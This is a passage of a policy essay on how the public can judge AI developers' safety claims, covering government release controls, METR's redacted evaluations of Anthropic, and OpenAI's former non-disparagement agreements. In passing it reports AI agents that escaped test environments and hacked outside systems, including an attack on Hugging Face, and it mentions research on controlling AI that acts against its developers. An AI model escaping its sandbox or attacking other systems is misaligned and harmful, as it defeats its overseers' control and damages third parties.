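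Some developers may also be able to avoid review by publishing their models' weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be the worst outcome, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The leading American companies are unlikely to do this, since they make their money by charging for access.

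### What cooperation shows when refusal is expensive

Before June 2026, developers could easily decline to give CAISI early access, so giving it was modest evidence of good faith, though testing also brought them free expert advice. The ban on Fable made such cooperation much harder to interpret.

In the earlier model, a careless developer refused a limit it could not escape because accepting had an expected cost of $4 billion and being trusted was worth only $2 billion. Suppose that refusing now leads to a ban that costs it $3 billion. Accepting would still lose it $2 billion overall, but refusing would lose it more, so it accepts. The careful developer accepts as before. Once the penalty for refusing exceeds $2 billion, both developers accept, so an outsider cannot learn from their cooperation which one is careful.

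When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years before the ban, so it probably would have offered some of this anyway. But it made these commitments just as it got its best product back, and a company that cared only about sales would have made them too.

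A developer's actions are more informative when officials did not demand them. A developer could give testers more time than they asked for, let them publish without its approval, or report a failure that they had missed. Refusing a government demand can also be a good signal when the government punishes the refusal. Early in 2026 Anthropic declined to supply the Pentagon with a model without its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Pentagon's offices and contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic kept its restriction at real expense, which is evidence that it will sometimes honour a stated limit under pressure. However, this limit concerned how customers use its models, not whether to release a dangerous one.

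### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished its voluntary framework around 1 August and has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy seeking the text, the names of the participating companies and information on the scheme's legal authority. The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

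On 30 October the White House's cyber office told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office cited exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws, and the government's internal communications. The exemption for internal communications fits a draft memo better than finished terms for private companies.

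There are decent reasons to keep part of the framework secret, but probably not all 60 pages. If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the agency. Without revealing the test, officials could still say how long a review lasts, whether they can extend it, how a company can appeal and whether it can leave.

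Without seeing the procedure, an outsider cannot estimate how likely the limit is to ever affect a developer, or what the developer would lose by escaping it. A company may have given up a great deal of control or only agreed to a formality. When a release goes ahead, the public can't tell whether testers found nothing, found a problem that the company fixed, or never saw the model. Tech Policy Press argues that a classified ability test should be only a first screen, which officials combine with other evidence such as later changes to the model, how the developer releases it and how widely people use it. Outsiders can't check whether the framework works this way.

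Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose its early access, and the public would then lose a tester that doesn't answer to the US government.

### Using the power for other ends

A government that can delay a release can ask for something in exchange for allowing it. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the other, or delaying one company's model to help a rival in which the president's family has invested. Officials might also demand changes to a model's political answers. Conner presents no evidence that any of this has happened. The worry is that secret rules could let it happen without anyone finding out.

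Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the ban on Fable look suspicious. The government had been in conflict with the company for about four months when it imposed the ban, and it used an untested legal theory over a weakness that other models apparently shared. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That could mean protection against foreign hackers or something much broader.

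Other evidence suggests that officials were really concerned about security. Amazon's report was genuine, the ban ended once Anthropic had blocked the technique, and officials also restricted OpenAI, which had just signed a contract with the Pentagon. Conner concedes that another administration might have done the same. Fear of hacking probably explains most of what happened in June, but hostility to Anthropic may explain why the company received an immediate ban while OpenAI received a request.

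Officials may also want an unreleased model for their own use. The NSA decides which models the framework covers, and it also spies on foreign computer networks and helps defend American ones. Up to a month of exclusive access to the world's best hacking model would be valuable to such an agency. The June order provides for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but those limits are not public.

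A developer that accepts government control also accepts control by later governments. The James Madison Institute warns that a choke point created with good intentions will become a political tool for whoever inherits it. This gives even a careful developer a reason to refuse some forms of government power.

### Europe's powers over models on the market

The European Commission's powers differ from Washington's in almost every respect. They are set out in a published law, the EU's AI Act, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. They apply mainly after a model is released. A developer must notify the Commission when it has a model powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules, but it does not need permission to release it.

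Besides fining companies, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents and, if the documents aren't enough, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model and its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw the model. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them legally binding, so the company can't quietly drop them.

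Until August the Commission could get access to models only with companies' consent. PPC Land reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, almost two months after the model's launch in April. A developer that now gives the Commission access may only be anticipating a formal demand, so cooperation has lost some of its value as a signal in Europe too. But the penalties for refusing are public, and a company can appeal against them, so outsiders can at least estimate how much pressure the company was under.

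The Commission's first major use of these powers may involve models that were not yet on sale. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents. The Commission could reply that the exemption no longer applies once an agent attacks outside computers. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could recall a model from millions of customers but do little about a more dangerous one that only the developer's staff use.

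### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to give the US government such powers by statute, but none has become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a programme of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported that the sponsors of the first FRONTIER Act, in July, wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

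| Arrangement | Access to test | Power over a release | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK testing agreements | By consent | None | Leave, or share the model after release |
| June 2026 order, as written | By consent, for up to 30 days | None | Decline to take part |
| Export-control letter, June 2026 | Not part of the process | Immediate ban on foreign users | Negotiate, or sue |
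| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand it | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the market | Appeal, or stay out of the EU |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluation programme | Can block a dangerous model | Release before the regulator sees the danger |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluation programme | Approval needed before release | Keep the most capable models for internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Can block a dangerous model; can limit how fast abilities grow | Hide work from the evaluators |

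The last three entries in the right-hand column are guesses about how companies would respond, and the final texts might prevent some of them.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and lets a release go ahead unless the government steps in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act instead requires approval before an advanced model is released, which gives managers a reason to keep the regulator informed. But requiring approval for every model would also let officials bargain over each one. After June 2026, that is a serious drawback, and it makes the right to a quick decision and an independent appeal essential.

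The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Instead of first hearing about a model days before its launch, these evaluators could watch it during training, see how staff respond to bad results and learn about models the company never intends to sell. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

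Other industries already have inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations them at nuclear power plants and rotates them every few years so they don't grow too close to the operator. AI evaluators would face a stronger temptation than most inspectors, since the company they inspect could later offer them several times their government salary. They would need a protected way to report what they see, and someone with the power to act on it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and developers now replace their best models much faster than that.

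### When a developer backs a power over itself

On the day it lost Fable, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", including Anthropic's own, as part of a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A careless company seems unlikely to ask for this, but the request's value as a signal depends on the details of the law Anthropic wants.

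In October *Politico* published Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected to the "enormously high bar" for blocking a model and to wording that seemed intended to stop states from blocking one.

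What Anthropic's support reveals depends heavily on the legal standard. Suppose that a regulator who can act on good evidence of danger would block one in five of a careless developer's releases, each worth $20 billion. The law's expected cost to that developer is $4 billion per release. If the regulator must instead prove that catastrophe is imminent, and so blocks only one release in 50, the expected cost falls to $0.4 billion. A careless developer that would gain $2 billion in trust from backing either law would back the second but not the first. It would gain even more from the second law if the alternative was a government that could withdraw its model overnight by letter.

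A company also gives up less by supporting a bill than by obeying a law, because the bill may never pass. The company can also praise the principle in public while its lobbyists weaken the text in private. A leaked draft is better evidence than a public statement because it contains the terms a company proposed when it did not expect outsiders to read them.

A demanding standard is defensible. Anthropic had just lost its best product over what it considered a minor flaw, and a court could have required the government to produce evidence. Even Conner, who wants Congress to regulate these models, would give the president only a temporary power to restrict them, subject to disclosure and judicial review. But fear of federal abuse does not explain why a bill should also limit the states, which had no part in the ban. Anthropic later said it would rewrite its wording on state law, which it called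 "not precise enough".

Dario Amodei replied to Calvin that the bill and other matters could have been handled better, but that Anthropic's record contained many costly signals. He listed the company's support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, its strict filters on biology questions and its delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these came at substantial cost, but notes that other considerations forced the company's decision in several cases. None of these actions gave a government the power to stop a release.

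A more convincing bill would let a regulator pause a release for a few weeks on reasonable evidence of serious danger, and require court approval for any extension. An honest developer would lose some weeks to false alarms, but officials could not keep a model off the market out of spite. A careless developer would have much more to fear from this law than from Anthropic's draft, so a company that lobbied for it and left stronger state laws alone would give outsiders better evidence of its intentions.

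## Outside evaluators who can look and publish but not block

A developer can also let private evaluators examine its models and records. They have no legal power over the developer, so they cannot delay a release or impose a fine, but they can reach their own view and publish it. The contract determines how much control, if any, the developer gives up over what the evaluators examine, who learns about it and what the public can read.

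METR, the nonprofit that first proposed safety frameworks, has published several such evaluations. It opens its recent reports by stating what the company had a right to remove, so outsiders can compare terms across projects.

### What the contract settles

An evaluator who reads only a company's written safety argument can find faults in the reasoning but can't check the facts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026 when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". METR had more access in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning.

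Access is of little use to outside evaluators without enough time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, for an assessment METR published in November. A developer could hand over the same records three days before a launch and reveal very little, because evaluators wouldn't have time to go through them.

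The most powerful right a developer can keep is a veto over publication. Anthropic had the right to veto the lightweight review or redact any part of it. It did neither, but if it had vetoed the review, the public might never have known that METR wrote one. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's right prevents Anthropic from making redactions without readers knowing, so they can judge how much to discount the findings.

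The contract may also limit who can see confidential information. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by codename. Developers would be unlikely to grant deep access without such rules, but the rules leave few people able to check the evaluators' work.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models. This avoids one problem from the Gujarat audit trial, in which factories under the old rules chose and paid their own auditors. But even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it at its own discretion.

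| METR's work | What METR could examine | The company's control over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four developers, early 2026 | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | Each company approved the non-public evidence that appeared | Nothing important, except where METR noted it |
| Review of Anthropic's August section on misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
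| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, a private version of the risk report, staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose this | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted a great deal in the autumn, even though it had redacted nothing when it had the most power over the text. This is probably because METR saw far more in the autumn that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A report without redactions may therefore mean that the company was candid or that the evaluator saw nothing worth hiding.

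### The November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous abilities before anyone has safeguards ready. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied: figures on several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, forecasts for a future model, and about fifteen interviews with staff.

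METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement it could publish comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

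Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing material includes METR's reasons for believing AI is the main cause of the continuing speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also cut the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the speed-up will last. Cotra works at METR but not on this project, and had not seen the full text either.

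METR was about as open about the redactions as it could be. It put them at the top of the report, included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It also wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The public therefore got METR's verdict without most of the reasons for it. The published analyses alone are compatible with almost no speed-up or with a near tripling, so anyone confident in "around twice" is mostly trusting METR. This matters more because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently.

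Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would also help careless developers. But a company that cared only about protecting its lead would remove the same paragraphs, so the redactions don't show which motive Anthropic had.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November and asked for the unredacted version. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic will find this harder to refuse for the reason it has given, because a confidential copy would help rival developers only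 if it leaked. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company, which would take the decision away from Anthropic.

### Criticising the host

On the day it published the assessment, METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

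The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

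In early November Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's criticism may have hastened this announcement, but Anthropic was already moving toward it. The difference between the public and private versions of the August report is better evidence of what an evaluator adds, because no outsider could have found it without reading the private version.

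In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because evidence that emerged after the model's release supported it.

Anthropic gave METR more access after the May review, which is good evidence that it can tolerate public criticism. But METR agreed both times that the immediate risk was low, so Anthropic has yet to face an invited evaluator who tells the public that a model is too dangerous to release. The November criticism may also have been partly welcome. Anthropic was two weeks from listing its shares, and some investors would have liked to hear that its research was going faster than it had admitted.

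### METR's work at OpenAI

OpenAI joined the spring pilot alongside three rivals. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to a thread by METR reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR (2026) also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Since all four companies joined the pilot, joining doesn't help an outsider tell them apart. Staying out might reveal more, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not among the five developers that METR names as past partners in such pilots, though METR may never have asked it.

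In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might act against their developers. METR describes the investigation as brief and independent. Such an investigation can establish what the models did, but it is less suited to explaining why OpenAI's staff resumed the tests on 7 July, which matters more for judging the company. Unlike California's investigators, invited evaluators depend on what the company agrees to show them.

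METR later got access to Anthropic's research data and called that access unprecedented, so OpenAI had apparently not opened its own research records to the same extent. A developer can also limit what an evaluator learns by restricting what employees may tell the evaluator. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that, according to one of them, concerned contact with METR.

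### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. In the passage that SE Gyges quotes, Amodei asks the evaluators to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

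Anthropic had begun giving outside evaluators access by mid-October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff had workspace in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, though Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. It also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic and other companies have also pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is looser than Amodei's, since a company could honour it with a short annual visit.

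These evaluators have no power over a release. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot dismiss them. SE Gyges argues that METR has neither advantage, has too few staff, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

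SE Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its two November reports, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that METR would simply protect Anthropic. Anthropic can still revoke METR's access, but if it did so after a critical report, journalists and investors would ask why. It could more easily reduce the access gradually, or favour an evaluator that causes it less trouble. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it has more to lose by offending the company than METR does.

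Even a fully independent evaluator may be able to verify little. METR said the practices it used in its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" more than the science supports. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. People who never see a company's books can still rely on an accountant's signature, because accountants work to shared standards. An AI evaluator's verdict is closer to an expert opinion, so other experts need to see the evidence behind it. Anthropic's redactions are therefore more damaging than similar cuts in a financial audit would be.

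### Publication compared with an unused veto

The right to publish can restrain a developer more than a weak veto does. In the earlier model, the poorly informed committee blocked 3% of releases, at an expected cost of $0.6 billion to a careless developer. Suppose that 30% of releases again deserve an objection, and that an evaluator with deep access learns the facts half the time. The evaluator would then have something damaging to publish on 15% of releases. If each damaging report costs the developer more than $4 billion, the expected cost exceeds $0.6 billion (0.15 × $4 billion), and the evaluator restrains the developer more than the committee does.

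A listed company could plausibly lose that much. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, a fall of less than 0.3% in its share price would cost its shareholders $4 billion. A damaging report also leaves a public record that an attorney general or a court can use. Outsiders learned of the two delays by OpenAI's committee only because its chair had to testify. But if redactions hide two out of three damaging findings, each of the remaining reports would have to cost the developer $12 billion to match the committee.

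Publication can also come too late. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November. A company may fix its next model after a warning, but it can't recall one whose weights a thief has already copied. A committee with a veto and good information would be far better in such a case.

Agreeing to let an evaluator publish also works less well as a signal than as a restraint. In the model, a careless developer gains $2 billion from being trusted, so it would refuse the evaluator only if each damaging report cost it more than about $13 billion. Otherwise it would let the evaluator in and accept an occasional damaging report.

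The signal weakens further if the developer chooses which models to submit. Suppose it builds ten models, knows that three are dangerous and shows the evaluator only the other seven. The public then reads seven accurate, favourable reports and learns nothing about the dangerous three. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British government's testers, a month before it announced METR's new access. Anthropic may have had a good reason, and the unpublished American framework might restrict what developers can share with foreign governments. But an outsider can't tell a good reason from a wish to avoid a particular examiner. A developer could remove most of that doubt by naming its evaluators and committing to submit every major model to them before it knows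 how the models will perform.

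## Releasing former employees from agreements not to criticise

An outside evaluator sees only what a developer agrees to show, whereas former employees have already seen how the company works. The developer can't take that knowledge back, but it can try to keep them quiet with a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids them to criticise the company, even truthfully. For years OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign one. In May 2024, six days after a journalist revealed the practice, it released most of them from these agreements.

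### What people signed when they left OpenAI

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a share of the company's value. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and people in Silicon Valley normally regard vested equity as theirs, like salary already in the bank. OpenAI was then worth about $80 billion, and one employee's vested equity could be worth millions. The exit letter and General Release that OpenAI (2024) gave to leavers, together with emails obtained by Vox, show what choice they faced:

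1. The employee resigned and received a letter. It gave them 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity.
2. The release they had to sign lapsed after seven days. All it offered in return for a signature was the equity they had already earned.
3. Employees who asked for more time to find a lawyer met resistance. OpenAI told one who wanted another two weeks that not signing "could impact your equity".
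4. One employee hired a lawyer and still refused, so OpenAI changed the threat. It now said he could not join future tender offers, the occasional sales at which investors buy shares from staff. Shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way, so he would have owned something he could not turn into money.

Anyone who signed agreed never to make "disparaging" statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, even if they were true. They also had to keep the terms secret for ever from everyone except close family and professional advisers, and were liable if any of those people disclosed them. OpenAI could demand that anyone who broke the agreement return the equity and pay damages and legal fees. Disputes went to private arbitration. The release still allowed signatories to give information to government agencies and obey court orders.

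*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that even acknowledging OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement would break it. Outsiders who didn't know this, and who noticed how rarely former employees criticised OpenAI, might reasonably have concluded that they had few complaints. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted shortly after the story broke, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements since 2017.

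Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company in April 2024. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he could say publicly what he had given up, which helped expose the agreements.

### Six days in May 2024

Piper's article appeared on Friday 17 May. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a new policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

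Sam Altman apologised the next day. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". On 22 May Vox published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. The founding papers of the company that held employees' equity gave OpenAI several ways to cancel that equity or block its sale. They were signed in April 2023, and all three signatures were Altman's.

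Altman's signature proves only that he could have known about the clauses. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared, and he may not have read this one. But these documents governed the pay of the people OpenAI most needed to keep. The company has not explained how the clauses got into them without his noticing, and when Vox asked, Kwon replied with an apology.

Kwon had also told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI was still issuing exit papers with these terms on 29 April.

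Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the agreement was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements* quotes OpenAI as saying that they "may have been informed" that they had to sign to keep their equity, although they had been told in a letter that they were required to.

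### Why a release can be a strong signal

Before the release, OpenAI could decide case by case whether to punish a critic. Giving up that discretion gives hundreds of former employees the power to damage the company. They know where the problems were, and they can choose when to speak.

In the earlier model, being trusted is worth $2 billion to a developer. Suppose a careless developer has a secret that would cost it $10 billion if it came out. Suppose also that 500 former employees know the secret, and that each, once free, has an independent 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them does is

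1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Releasing former employees would cost the careless developer an expected $9.9 billion or so, so it keeps its agreements in place. If the careful developer's worst secret would cost it only $1 billion, it grants the release. Paying off the most likely critic wouldn't be enough for the careless developer, because hundreds of other potential critics would remain.

Releasing former employees also harms an honest company less than it might seem to, because the company can still sue for defamation over damaging falsehoods. It mainly gives up protection against true statements and honest opinions, which a careless developer has more reason to fear than a careful one.

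A written release is also hard for a company to take back, though OpenAI's releases left some doubt. Beth Barnes of METR, who had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI, pointed out that it could be modified only in a document signed by both sides, but OpenAI had just sent her an email. Some people received a message that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, but that intention could change.

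The legal risk is probably small, though. The same paragraph of the agreement mentions waivers separately from amendments and does not require both signatures for a waiver. Courts can also hold a company to a promise that someone has reasonably relied on, as a former employee would by speaking out. Even if OpenAI could cancel the release for future statements, anything people had already revealed would remain public.

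Barnes had since received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. If so, OpenAI gave up few rights that a court would have upheld. But most people with millions at stake would rather not test a contract in arbitration, so the fear of enforcement was valuable to OpenAI even if the clause was unenforceable.

### A release that followed exposure

OpenAI could have made the same offer in April, when, by Kwon's account, the company knew about the problem and the public did not. An unprompted release then would have been good evidence that its leaders wanted people to speak freely. By 23 May, OpenAI needed to calm angry staff and fix a recruiting problem, so even a developer careless about safety would have had strong reasons to release former employees from the agreements.

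Because the agreements had become public, OpenAI was also giving up less by releasing people from them. If it had cancelled a critic's equity that month, the news coverage would probably have hurt it more than the criticism. Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, argued that enforcing one of these agreements would have looked extremely bad, so their main effect came from how constrained people felt.

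OpenAI went further than it had to, since it could have dropped the clause for future leavers and quietly left the old agreements in place. But Altman's first apology promised only to leave people's equity alone, and the company released people from the ban on criticism after a few more days of pressure. The release is therefore modest evidence that OpenAI was willing to repair a wrong once the public knew about it, and very little evidence about what it would have done if the public hadn't known.

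It was hard at first to check whether OpenAI had kept its word. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only five people who had publicly reported being released. The post asked others to come forward, borrowing an idea from internet companies. Some of these companies publish a statement that they have never received a secret government demand for data, and remove it if they receive one. If enough former employees announced that they were free to criticise OpenAI, the silence of the rest would be stronger evidence that they were not.

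One former employee explained in reply why so few had done so. OpenAI's email released him from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret, so, as he read it, he still could not mention that he had ever been under the ban. He had to ask the company's permission before he could talk about it.

Piper had better evidence than the count of public announcements. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the release all later told her they had received it, and many others said the same. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and been left out. Those who had left earlier sometimes had to write to OpenAI and ask. If OpenAI had released all 500 people and only one in a hundred wanted to say so publicly, one would expect five announcements.

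### Ways to keep people quiet anyway

Confidentiality is probably the most important restriction that remained. OpenAI's exit papers define protected information to include its strategies, practices, operational procedures and "philosophies". Barnes wrote that confidentiality duties like these already forbid any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. The release therefore let former employees give their opinion of OpenAI, but often not the evidence for it.

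In the model, if confidentiality leaves only 20 of the 500 former employees free to reveal the secret, the chance that someone does so falls from 99% to 18%. The expected cost of the release falls to $1.8 billion, so a careless developer would grant it to gain $2 billion in trust. No sensible company would drop confidentiality altogether, since former employees may know how to steal an AI model or build a better one. But a developer could exempt facts that bear on serious risks to the public, which would make its release much harder for a careless developer to fake.

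Mutual non-disparagement agreements cover few people, but some of them know more about OpenAI than almost anyone. Piper wrote that Ilya Sutskever had one, and that the OpenAI leaders who left to found Anthropic probably did too. OpenAI could have released them while keeping its own promise not to criticise them, but it chose not to. Sutskever eventually testified in court in 2026 despite his agreement.

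OpenAI also kept control over when people could sell their shares. The founding papers gave the company complete discretion over who could join a tender offer. When Vox asked whether it would exclude critics, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This answer covered people who had joined competitors but not people who had criticised OpenAI. Goldman (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees were due to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each in December 2024, so OpenAI had not shut out former staff as a group, though it could still have excluded individuals. A public offering would mostly end this power, because shareholders could sell on the stock market without the company's help after any initial waiting period.

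The company can still pay individual former employees not to criticise it. Someone who threatens to sue over a dismissal may accept a settlement that includes money and a new non-disparagement clause, and such settlements are often confidential. This is less coercive than OpenAI's old exit agreements, because the person receives something they did not already own, but the public learns just as little.

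Employees who leave OpenAI in the future will depend on its continuing goodwill to be free to criticise it. The company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its "standard" departure papers, which leaves room for special terms in difficult cases, and it could also put the clauses back in the standard papers. A new clause would be harder to hide because journalists and departing staff now know to look for one, but the old one stayed secret for at least five years although hundreds of people knew about it.

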